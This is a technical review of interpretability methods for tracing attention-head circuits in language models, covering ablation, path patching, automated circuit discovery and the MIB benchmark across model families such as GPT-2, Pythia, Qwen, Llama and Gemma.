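Measuring the loss on ordinary text helps show whether removing heads damages the task specifically or the whole model. In the 51-million-parameter model from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing four heads in layer 0 cut recall of the code word to 15%, and removing all 16 heads in that layer cut it to 13%. Loss on ordinary text rose only from 1.71 to 1.82 without the four heads, but to 3.96 without all 16. Removing the four therefore did nearly all the damage to the task and very little to the rest of the model. A test on randomly chosen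 heads from layer 0 could not have shown this as directly.

### What the comparison can establish

Xu's main finding is that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same primary group at a comparable effect size. Effect sizes nearly always differ, so this claim would be hard to refute. Xu names the previous-token heads as the primary group in five combinations, including variable binding in both OLMo (−32) and OLMoE (−38). IOI is the only task on which the three models have three clearly different primary groups.

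Xu tested several groups of heads per task and labeled "primary" whichever did the most damage when ablated, even if the lead was small and the groups differed in size. Selecting the heads by their attention limits selection bias, but Xu compared the groups' damage without a held-out set of prompts. The ranking can also depend on the measure. In OLMoE's greater-than results, ablating the previous-token heads lowers accuracy more (6.0 points against 4.6), but ablating the task's own candidates lowers the margin more (2.33 against 2.21).

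The thresholds come from the same study as the results, and Xu relaxes them for more than OLMo's name movers. Xu counts OLMo's successor candidates as a primary cause, though their effect is 1.4 times the random effect and the definition requires three times. Removing OLMoE's previous-token heads raised IOI accuracy by 26 points, which fits the definition of an interferer, but Xu lists the result as null. The five outcomes are useful descriptions, but the thresholds need to be tested on tasks and models that weren't used to set them.

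Because the study tested only one model per family, it also can't tell whether a difference comes from how a family is built and trained or from chance variation in one training run. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* trained its small model six times with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. In one copy, recall depended on four heads in layer 0, and removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. In another copy, removing four heads in those last two layers lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Two Pythia models trained with different seeds might therefore differ as much as Pythia and OLMo do, and nobody has retrained the 1B models to check.

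The three checkpoints respond very differently to the same test. Removing the previous-token heads nearly eliminates IOI accuracy in Pythia and slightly raises it in OLMo. But the S-inhibition heads matter in both, so the result is better described as a partial replication than as a failure.

### The proposed rule for mixture-of-experts models

Xu also hypothesizes that mixture-of-experts models of this size build their solutions to more complex tasks on top of their previous-token heads, unless the task directly calls for another attention pattern. In OLMoE, the previous-token heads are the primary cause of the model's behavior on greater-than, successor sequences and variable binding. IOI is the exception, which Xu attributes to the task consisting of copying a name at the last position.

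Xu calls this a starting hypothesis, and the evidence is weaker than a count of three tasks out of four suggests. On greater-than, the lead in accuracy is about seven of the 500 prompts, and it reverses when measured by margin. On variable binding, OLMo has the same primary group even though it is a dense model. The third task is successor sequences, where removing OLMoE's previous-token heads caused a 58-point drop. The contrast with OLMo on that task depends on OLMo's layer-0 candidates, which have the weakest control in the study. OLMoE's previous-token group also includes at least one layer-0 head and has no ten-draw control.

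The exception also makes the rule too easy to defend, because a researcher could explain any failure by saying that the task needed another pattern. In a fair test, researchers would decide which tasks are exceptions before running the ablations. Xu suggests trying other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and DBRX.

Even if the pattern holds there, it may have a different cause. In a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) suppressed a single attention head. The average probability of choosing the top four experts fell by 54%, and the right answers dropped in the model's rankings. Removing OLMoE's previous-token heads could likewise send tokens to the wrong experts, and the model could then fail the task even if the task doesn't depend on the previous token. A researcher can test this by repeating the ablation while forcing each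 token to use the same experts it used in the intact model. If accuracy recovers, most of the damage came from the routing.

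## Tracing the connections between heads with path patching

Xu's ablations suggest that Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B both depend on their S-inhibition heads for IOI, but they don't show what those heads act on. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. In another model, heads with the same attention pattern could write directly to the logits or feed heads with a role that GPT-2 small lacks. Path patching can distinguish these cases. It changes what one head, the sender, passes to another, the receiver, and blocks the sender's influence through other heads.

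### The four runs

Wang and colleagues introduced the method for the IOI circuit. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 7.3 affects the query of head 9.9. The original prompt is the running example, and the counterfactual uses three different names, so no name repeats. The test takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the counterfactual and save every head's output.
2. Run the original and save every head's output.
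3. Run the original again. Replace the output of head 7.3 with its counterfactual value, and freeze every other head at its value from run 2. Save the query that head 9.9 would compute from this altered residual stream.
4. Run the original a last time with nothing frozen, but give head 9.9 the saved query. Record the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads isolates the connection. Otherwise, head 7.3 could change head 8.6, which could then change the query of head 9.9, and the test would count this indirect effect as a direct effect of 7.3. Run 3 recomputes the MLP blocks, so a "direct" connection can pass through an MLP block but not through another attention head.

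Wang and colleagues averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Dividing this change by the original logit difference makes models with different baselines easier to compare. If patching a path lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.8, the path accounts for 20% of the original difference.

The logit difference can understate a connection because run 4 recomputes everything after the receiver, which may let backup heads compensate. The researcher should also record the receiver's attention. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The same shift in a target model would be evidence for the connection even if the logit difference hardly changed.

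### Working backwards from the output

The first receiver is the final state of the residual stream, which determines the logits. This round needs no prior knowledge of the circuit, since the researcher simply tries every head as a sender. The heads it finds become the receivers for the next round. In GPT-2 small, the search went as follows:

| Receiver | Position | Senders found |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | "to" | Name movers 9.6, 9.9, 10.0; negative name movers 10.7, 11.10 |
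| Name movers' queries | "to" | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| S-inhibition heads' values | Second "John" | Duplicate-token heads 0.1, 3.0; induction heads 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition heads' keys | Second "John" | Fuzzy heads 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 |
| Induction heads' keys | "went" | Previous-token heads 2.2, 4.11 |

To repeat this in another model, a researcher reuses the roles and positions but not the head numbers. Path patching only identifies important heads, as *The Same But Different* (2024) points out, so each round should end with the attention and copying tests for the relevant role. Only heads that pass should become receivers under that role's name.

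Wang and colleagues focused on the name movers' queries because these heads copy whatever they attend to, and because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about which name will repeat. But a target model may use a different input. For example, GPT-2 small could have built its induction heads through their queries, since Olsson and colleagues had seen evidence of that method in GPT-2, but Wang and colleagues tested those queries and found no significant effect. Testing all three inputs takes more work but avoids mistaking a connection through a different input for a missing one.

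Ablating the heads from the first round and then repeating that round is also worthwhile, and is how the backup name movers were found. Of these eight heads, four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two attended mainly to "John". Head 10.7, which normally lowers the right answer's logit, raised it after the ablation.

In many newer models, groups of query heads share keys and values, which complicates path patching. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this problem by patching each query head's own output. That works for senders, but the third round of the IOI search has to change the receivers' values. The TransformerLens library gives each query head its own copy of the shared weights, so code can change one head's values alone. But in the real model, a sender that changes a shared value changes it for the whole group, so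 the researcher should also test the group as a receiver.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* also uses two controls for activation patching that would suit path patching. The first takes the replacement activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with unrelated tokens. The second patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. In IOI, the first control could use new names in the same pattern, which would show how much of a connection's effect depends on the particular names.

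Path patching takes a lot of compute because each sender needs its own third and fourth run. Testing all 1,024 heads of Llama 3 8B on 200 prompt pairs takes about 410,000 runs per set of receivers, though skipping heads that come after the receivers reduces this. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B but used Gemma-2-2B for path patching because of the compute required. The traced connections are therefore those of a much smaller model from a different family. For one of the two tasks, the 33 heads selected by the first cut-off could not do the task well enough, and the final circuit had 41 heads.

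### How much a set of paths explains

A large drop after patching one path shows that the path matters, but not that the researcher has found all the important ones. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths and turned the test around. They patch every path outside the proposed set and check whether the model still behaves as before:

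proportion explained = 1 − (average change when only the other paths are patched) / (average change when all paths are patched)

Path patching was tested on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP blocks. In the standard account, an induction head's key depends on a previous-token head, while its query and value depend only on the tokens at their own positions. This account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, and paths from a few more recent tokens, raised this to 55.2%. One of the two induction heads also tended to repeat earlier tokens whether or not they fit the pattern, and allowing for that raised the total to 73.5%. So in a target model, a connection from a previous-token head to an induction head can be real and still explain only a small part of what the induction head does.

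A high score still doesn't mean that the set is complete. If five identical heads contribute to the answer and any three are enough to determine it, a hypothesis that includes only three scores 100%. The score also applies only to the prompts tested. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the change on each prompt before averaging, so that a gain on one prompt can't cancel a loss on another. Such cancellation is possible in the faithfulness score for the IOI circuit, which compares two averages.

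### IOI in GPT-2 medium

The first full attempt to trace the IOI circuit in a second model stayed within the GPT-2 family. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads and preferred the right name on all 1,000 of their prompts. They ran three rounds of path patching. The first found a large group of mover heads, including 15.14, 16.15 and 17.4. Patching into those heads' queries led to three inhibition heads, and patching into the inhibition heads' values led to induction and duplicate-token heads. (The paper gives the third inhibition head as 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others, so a replication should check both.)

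This matches the connections in GPT-2 small well and is much more complete than Wang and colleagues' preliminary look at the same model. The three rounds do not trace the link between previous-token and induction heads.

The main difference from GPT-2 small is the negative mover head, 19.1. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower the right answer's logit. Head 19.1 attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the wrong answer's logit, and it contributes more to the logit difference than any other head. Patching into its query pointed to heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, a mostly separate set from the inhibition heads that steer the ordinary movers.

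Merullo and colleagues then used a second task to test the connection between inhibition and mover heads. GPT-2 medium had to name the colour of one of three objects, and it scored only 49.6%. It always answered with one of the three colours, but its inhibition heads spread their attention over all of them. If these heads steer the mover heads away from the colours they attend to, forcing the inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours should raise accuracy. This intervention raised accuracy to 81.5%, and forcing head 19.1 to attend to the wrong colours too raised it to 93.7%.

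Accuracy alone would be weak evidence of the connection, since inhibition head 12.3 also affects the logits directly. But the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, as expected if the inhibition heads influence them. A researcher could run a similar experiment in another model family by forcing the candidate S-inhibition heads to attend to "Mary" and checking whether the name movers shift their attention to "John".

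### IOI across sizes of Pythia

Tigges and colleagues traced the circuit in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used a two-part rule to admit heads, rather than judging each connection by eye. A head had to score above 10% on the test for its role, such as the copying test for name movers, and ablating it through path patching had to lower the logit difference.

S-inhibition heads had to pass a further test. Removing their position signal while keeping their name signal had to lower the logit difference, reduce the name movers' attention to the indirect object and increase their attention to the subject. Induction and duplicate-token heads needed only an above-average attention score and then a manual check.

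The 10% threshold is lenient for copying, since even an average head in GPT-2 small might pass it. Most heads that are excluded probably fail on the path-patching effect instead. Requiring ablation to lower the logit difference would exclude GPT-2 small's negative name movers, so a rule meant for several families should admit heads by the size of their effect and record its direction separately.

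For each step of the algorithm, they then calculated how much of the effect on the receivers came from heads with a known role:

step ratio = (sum of absolute effects of heads with the expected role) / (sum of absolute effects of all heads)

Suppose three name-mover or copy-suppression heads change the logit difference by −0.8, −0.5 and +0.2, and two unclassified heads change it by −0.3 and +0.2. The ratio is 1.5 / 2.0, or 75%.

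| Step | Heads in the numerator | Receiver | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output the name | Name movers and copy-suppression heads | Logits | Above 70% |
| Steer attention | S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Generally above 50% |
| Detect the repeat | Induction and duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

The ratios stayed fairly stable through training once the circuit had formed, even as individual heads changed roles. They were also high in the larger models. This is good evidence that models of different sizes use the same three steps, though up to half of the effect at the earlier steps may come from unclassified heads.

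Comparing ratios across families needs some care because the denominator sums absolute values, so noise adds up instead of cancelling. If a larger model had the same five heads plus 1,000 others that each changed the logit difference by 0.001 in a random direction, the ratio would fall from 75% to 50% without any change in the circuit. Subtracting the average effect of patching heads between two equivalent prompts would reduce this bias.

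Two details differed from GPT-2 small. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although the larger Pythia models do. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of an earlier token that the model is already likely to predict, and in Pythia they help because they act on the wrong name. Tigges and colleagues suggest that both names are already likely by that point and that the heads suppress the one that appears more often.

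The second difference also appears between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, so it isn't a difference between families. Like Pythia's copy-suppression heads, head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium helps by suppressing the subject and isn't steered by the S-inhibition heads. The absence of duplicate-token heads isn't a family trait either, because only one size of Pythia lacks them.

Some role labels from this work may not hold outside IOI. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* rechecked head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which Tigges and colleagues had called a previous-token head. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The Pythia models also all share an architecture and training setup, and Tigges and colleagues say their results may not extend to other families.

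### Number comparison in four Qwen models

Bhardia and colleagues compared Qwen, Llama and Gemma on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They first patched each head's output at the last position and picked the heads with the largest effects as receivers. They then patched the paths from other heads into those receivers. On their scale, 0 means the model still answers as it did on the swapped prompt, and 1 means patching fully restores the original answer.

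| Model | Strongest heads | Strongest connections reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 (0.371), 24.7 (0.204) | 20.12 → 24.5 (0.149), 20.12 → 24.7 (0.105) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 (0.317), 17.11 (0.277) | 13.11 → 15.9 (0.404), 15.9 → 17.1 (0.246), 15.9 → 17.11 (0.153) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 (0.217), 20.1 (0.126) | 18.4 → 19.23 (0.062), 0.3 → 18.15 (0.043) |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 (0.332), 23.0 (0.168) | 22.6 → 23.0 (0.019), 22.6 → 27.8 (0.010) |

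In Qwen2.5-3B, head 20.12 feeds both of the heads that matter most. Its close analogue in Qwen3-1.7B, head 15.9, feeds heads 17.1 and 17.11. The models come from different generations of Qwen and have different numbers of layers, so the match supports describing a circuit by its connections.

The paper reports a consistent structure in all four Qwen models, but the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B give it little support. The strongest connection in Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.062 and doesn't involve the model's strongest head. In Qwen3-4B, the four highest-scoring connections all involve head 22.6, which isn't among the model's ten strongest heads. The strongest head, 22.5, isn't in any listed connection. If 22.6 is a misprint for 22.5, the connections do involve the strongest head, but they are very weak.

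The paper also describes a split into "yes" and "no" branches. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 24.5 contributes most to an MLP neuron that promotes "Yes", and head 24.7 contributes most to one that promotes "No". In Qwen3-1.7B, the main contributor to the "No" neuron is head 17.9, which is not one of the two heads that head 15.9 feeds. The evidence is therefore stronger for the shared sender than for the two branches.

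The scores for heads and connections may not be comparable either. Patching the whole output of head 15.9 at the last position scored 0.167, yet patching only the input it receives from head 13.11 scored 0.404. Replacing one input to a head would not normally have a larger effect than replacing its entire output, so the second experiment probably changed other positions as well.

### Why the search stopped in Llama and Gemma

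Bhardia and colleagues did not run path patching on Llama 3 8B or Gemma 2 9B. They argued that the top heads there did not stand out enough to serve as receivers, and concluded that the computation was spread over many heads. Their own head scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama:

| Model | Top head | Second | Third | Top head's share of the ten highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.371 | 0.204 | 0.073 | 43% |
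| Llama 3 8B | 0.232 | 0.090 | 0.065 | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.332 | 0.168 | 0.161 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.217 | 0.126 | 0.118 | 21% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.167 | 21% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.068 | 16% |

Llama's top head, head 15.4, scores 2.6 times as high as the next one. In Qwen2.5-7B, which the study did trace, the ratio is 1.7. By these figures, Llama has a clearer receiver than three of the four Qwen models. Gemma's top head scores only slightly higher than the next one, and all of Gemma's scores are low.

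The conclusion about Llama therefore depends mostly on a second argument, which uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along the top two directions and checked whether the "yes" and "no" prompts formed separate groups. In the Qwen models, the groups separated only after the layer with the top heads. In Llama, they were already separate in the input to layer 13, two layers before head 15.4. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, well before the top head in layer 25. The researchers concluded that the top heads in Llama and Gemma amplify an existing signal, whereas those in Qwen create it.

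These plots are correlational, so they show that a difference is present but not that the model uses it. They can also miss a signal that lies outside the top two directions, and the path-patching results for Qwen2.5-3B suggest that this may have happened. If head 20.12 changes the answer through heads in layer 24, some information about the answer must exist before layer 24, even though the plot shows no separation there. That information may lie in another direction or at another token position.

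Path patching is still worth doing when there is an earlier signal. The name movers in GPT-2 small act on a signal from earlier heads, and Wang and colleagues found the rest of the circuit by tracing it. In Llama, the separation before layer 13 suggests where to look. Heads 12.21, 13.12, 13.21 and 14.24 are all among the model's ten strongest and come before 15.4, so they are natural senders to test.

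The first round would have been the place to start with Gemma, because patching each head's path to the output doesn't require choosing receivers, but the study ran it only on the Qwen models. A researcher could also use Gemma's top ten heads together as the receiver, since path patching works with a set of heads. Bhardia and colleagues acknowledge that Llama and Gemma may have a distributed circuit that their tools missed, but still treat the result as evidence against universality. Llama's connections in particular are better described as untested.

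### Connections traced in more than one family

Another study shows that path patching can find receivers in both of these models. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", after which the expected answer to "3+3=" is 7. The counterfactual prompt used ordinary addition. In Gemma 2 9B, they worked backwards from the output and found three groups of heads:

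- **Consolidation heads**, in the last two layers, attend mostly to the current token and the start token. They seem to combine information just before the output.
- **Function induction heads** attend from the final "=" to the answers in the earlier examples and carry the "add one" rule to the new problem.
- **Previous-token heads** attend from each of those answers to the "=" before it. They feed the values of the function induction heads, probably by registering that the answer was not the expected one.

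The same search found all three groups in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, although Mistral's consolidation heads gave a weaker and less consistent signal. In Gemma, replacing the output of six function induction heads with their output on ordinary addition lowered accuracy on the altered task from 86% to 0%, and the model did ordinary addition every time. Replacing the output of six random heads had little effect.

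Among these studies, this is the strongest cross-family result for a set of connections. One weakness is that Ye and colleagues ran the search with only four examples per prompt to save computing power, and Gemma got just 33% of those prompts right. The ablation, on prompts with 16 examples, makes it less likely that the search picked the wrong heads. Ye and colleagues also found three more heads that helped carry the rule but had individual effects of only 1% to 2%, below the search's cut-off. A function spread over several heads can therefore still be traced if the cut-off is low enough.

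The task differs from number comparison, so the result doesn't show that Llama and Gemma share Qwen's circuit for comparing numbers. But it makes the choice of model an unlikely reason for finding no receivers.

More often, studies compare the heads across families but trace the connections in only one model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examined how cues in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, sway a model's choice. It found small sets of important heads in the middle and late layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, though the set was much more spread out in Qwen-14B. Some heads, called readers, attend to the cued answer, and others, called writers, affect the output while attending mostly elsewhere. The study tested the flow from readers to writers only in Gemma-2-2b, because nearly all the readers in the larger models had almost no effect when patched alone. Patching the readers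 as a group would be a fairer test, since their weak effects can add up.

Even in Gemma-2-2b, the writer heads also passed on effects from heads other than the readers, so the path through them was not specific to the readers. Path patching results should therefore include the sender's share of everything that reaches the receiver, as in the Pythia study, because the drop after patching one sender cannot reveal this.

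## Running automated circuit discovery on the target model

Automated circuit discovery scores every connection in the target model by its effect on the answer and keeps the ones that matter, whatever their role. Searching for known roles, by contrast, can only find heads that fit an existing description. If the target model solves IOI with a kind of head that GPT-2 small lacks, attention scores will not reveal it. Path patching may find it, but the researcher might then discard it because it doesn't match a known role.

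A fresh automated search is most useful when an expected role seems to be missing or when the known roles explain little of the effect. It returns a list of edges without explaining what they do, so it doesn't replace the search for roles. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues used an automated search to find heads, then tested those heads for known roles.

Running an automated search as well as looking for heads with known roles guards against seeing only what one expects. If the search finds a head with no known role, that head may do something the source model doesn't do. If it leaves out a head with the right role, that head may only correlate with the behavior, or it may be a backup that the search missed. The comparison also requires running the same search on the source model, because a hand-traced circuit and an automatically discovered one would probably differ even within one model.

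### Removing edges one at a time with ACDC

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, begins with the whole graph and removes edges greedily. It works backward from the output and treats each edge as follows:

1. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the counterfactual prompt, leaving earlier removals in place.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions now are from the full model's, using KL divergence over the whole vocabulary.
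3. If the divergence has grown by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

The edges left at the end form the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC on five Pythia models and tried 11 thresholds for each. Moving one step up or down from the chosen threshold changed the size of the circuit by a factor of two or three. (The paper's formula compares τ with the total divergence, not the increase. But its finished circuits have divergences of 0.24 to 0.50 with thresholds below 0.002, so the code must use the increase.)

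The circuit that ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests edges. If two edges carry the same signal and either one is enough, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. This is one reason repeated runs can return different circuits.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing each edge separately by using gradients. The gradient at a component's input gives the change in the logit difference per unit of change in that input, as long as the change is tiny. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is:

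score(u → v) = (a(original) − a(counterfactual)) · g

Here a is the output of u on each prompt, g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of v, and the dot is a dot product. A positive score predicts that patching the edge would lower the logit difference. Scoring all edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

The estimate fails when the effect isn't linear. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The logit difference rises by 1 for each unit until the number reaches 2, then stays flat. Patching the edge lowers the logit difference by 2, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 4 × 0 = 0. This could happen with a real head that already puts nearly all its attention on "Mary", because a slightly stronger query would change almost nothing.

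EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the gradient over m points between the two prompts. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, give the points as:

x(i) = (i / m) · original + (1 − i / m) · counterfactual, for i from 1 to m

With five steps, the number on the edge takes the values 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so it averages 0.4, and the score is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. That is much closer to the true effect of 2, and more steps would bring it closer. The usual version, EAP-IG-inputs, mixes the two prompts' token vectors and runs the model on the mixture. A slower version, EAP-IG-activations, mixes activations inside the model instead.

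*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

### Relevance patching and learned masks

Relevance patching keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit backward while keeping the total the same from layer to layer. It needs only one backward pass, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) treats it as a drop-in replacement for integrated gradients. But Li and Subramani found that the two methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. In two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Using one method on the source model and the other on the target could therefore create a difference unrelated to the models.

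Learned-mask methods find a circuit by training. They give each edge or component a weight between 0 (use the counterfactual value) and 1 (use the original), then use gradient descent to adjust the weights to preserve performance with as few components as possible. *IBCircuit* (2026) reports that its learned mask recovered the hand-traced IOI circuit in GPT-2 small better than ACDC did, but that ACDC did better on the greater-than task. Arora and colleagues' method, MAttr, picks a random circuit size at every training step, so one run ranks the components for all sizes.

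Masks can also help with backup heads, which mislead any method that scores components one at a time. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured this in GPT-2 small. Under ordinary patching, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 on IOI and their backups 0.74, so a search would have ranked the backups first. With later components held at their original values so that they couldn't compensate, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. The study's method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads do the most damage when patched together. It starts with large sets and shrinks them during training.

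### Cost as models grow

With one input per attention head, GPT-2 small has 11,611 possible edges and Llama 3.1 8B has about 543,000. Exact patching and ACDC need at least one run per edge for each prompt, and each run takes longer in a larger model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used about 736 GPU-hours for its ACDC pipeline, although its largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

| Method | Forward runs per prompt |
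|---|---|
| Exact edge patching, ACDC | Grows with the number of edges |
| EAP | Fixed |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Number of steps, usually five |
| EAP-IG-activations | Number of steps × number of layers |
| Learned masks | Set by the length of training |

Scoring whole heads instead of edges keeps exact patching practical up to larger model sizes. On Llama 3.1 8B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues needed 97 minutes to patch every head on the slowest task and 14 to 16 minutes to train JuntaLearner. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, exact patching took seconds to minutes and was two to eight times faster than training JuntaLearner. A researcher with a small target model therefore has little reason to approximate the effects of single heads.

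### Accuracy on the MIB benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a public benchmark for these methods. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark skips arithmetic for Qwen and Gemma because they split numbers into digits. It fixes the counterfactual for every prompt and defines faithfulness as:

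f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the average logit difference, and "empty" means every edge carries its counterfactual value. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. MIB measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and reports two summaries. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against size, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

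EAP-IG-inputs was the best of the original methods on average. On the private test set, its CMD for IOI was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. These low scores are weaker evidence than they look, because both summaries give most of their weight to large circuits. If a method's circuits recovered none of the model's behavior with up to 1% of the edges and all of it with 2% or more, its CMD would still be only about 0.014.

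*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round of outside entries. One team averaged the scores of three EAP variants with those of a learned mask that started from EAP-IG scores. This raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team recomputed edge scores on resampled training data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. Its CMD was generally as good as that of the best baselines, but it was much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama (0.45 against 0.14).

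In September 2026, MAttr led the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. MAttr's higher score means that its circuits produce a much larger logit difference in favour of the right answer than the full model does, as expected, since its training maximises that difference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR rewards this. They also measured how often circuits scored the right answer above the wrong one, giving small circuits more weight, and on this measure MAttr was sometimes slightly behind integrated gradients.

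In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's released circuits with their own JuntaLearner circuits. Across 12 combinations of task and model, their figures average to a CMD of about 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner, although MAttr recovered performance at smaller sizes. CMD is the better guide for testing whether a target model works like the source, because closeness to the model matters more for that purpose than a high score.

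CPR and CMD scores may also come from different circuits. EAP-IG scored 3.20 on CPR and 0.04 on CMD for IOI in Gemma. A single set of circuits can't produce both scores, because CPR can exceed 1 by no more than the CMD. One score probably comes from ranking edges by signed score and the other from ranking them by absolute score. A signed ranking leaves out components that oppose the right answer, such as GPT-2 small's negative name movers, so a researcher should choose one ranking and use it for both models.

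### Settings to hold equal

A difference between two discovered circuits is only informative if the searches were the same. Seven settings need to match:

| Setting | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|
| Prompts | In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit scores higher when the subject comes first, so the mix of name orders shifts the result |
| Counterfactuals | With a random replacement name, the task becomes choosing "Mary" over a name that isn't in the sentence |
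| Metric | KL divergence counts changes to every token, the logit difference only to the two names |
| Ablation type | EAP with mean ablation had a CMD of 0.29 on GPT-2 small's IOI, against 0.03 with counterfactual values |
| Unit | GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges with one input per head, but 32,491 with separate queries, keys and values |
| Token positions | The IOI circuit scores lower when the ablation covers all positions than when it spares the ones the circuit specifies |
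| Stopping rule | A fixed number of edges can be generous for one model and too few for another |

Counterfactual values do better in the ablation comparison partly because MIB also uses them for scoring. The comparison still shows how much worse the results are when the search uses one ablation method and the evaluation uses another.

The same prompts can elicit different behaviour in different models. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) ran EAP-IG on all 1,119 training questions from a hard science quiz, then separated the ones each model got wrong. Llama missed 211 and Qwen missed 460. A circuit from the full set would therefore reflect errors on 19% of the questions in Llama and 41% in Qwen.

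Counterfactuals are hard to match when a task has no natural minimal change. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a search that doesn't need counterfactuals. They take gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions that the paraphrases share. In GPT-2 small, the ten attention heads that the search ranked highest for IOI were all in the known circuit. The researcher still has to write the paraphrases, and the study used counterfactual activations to evaluate its circuits. They tested only GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, so it's unclear how well the method works in larger models.

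The choice of unit affects which claims the search can support. Li and Subramani built circuits for single prompts and measured how much of each circuit recurred on at least half of the prompts for the same task. With heads and whole MLP blocks as units, the median was 88.6% under EAP-IG, but with single MLP neurons it was 3.9%. But the neuron circuits were more specific to their task. Searching for heads in the source model and neurons or features in the target would therefore make it hard to separate real differences between the models from the unit's effects on recurrence and task specificity.

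Even with the same units, two architectures may not allow the same edges. In GPT-2 small, the MLP block in each layer runs after the attention heads and receives their output. In Pythia, the two run in parallel, so a head can't feed the MLP block in its own layer. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 edges in GPT-2 small have no counterpart in Pythia-160M. The researcher should list such edges before comparing the circuits, since the architecture alone explains their absence from the target's circuit.

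### Stopping at equal faithfulness

Most methods rank edges, and the researcher then decides how many to keep. Keeping the same number in both models is simple but unfair. Pythia-410M has 80,581 edges and Pythia 1B only 10,009, because the larger model has fewer layers and heads. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC kept an average of about 3,500 edges in Pythia-410M and 900 in Pythia 1B. A limit of 900 would have cut the Pythia-410M circuit to about a quarter of its size. Keeping the same percentage wouldn't work either, since ACDC kept an average of 4.4% of the edges in Pythia-410M and 9.1% in Pythia 1B.

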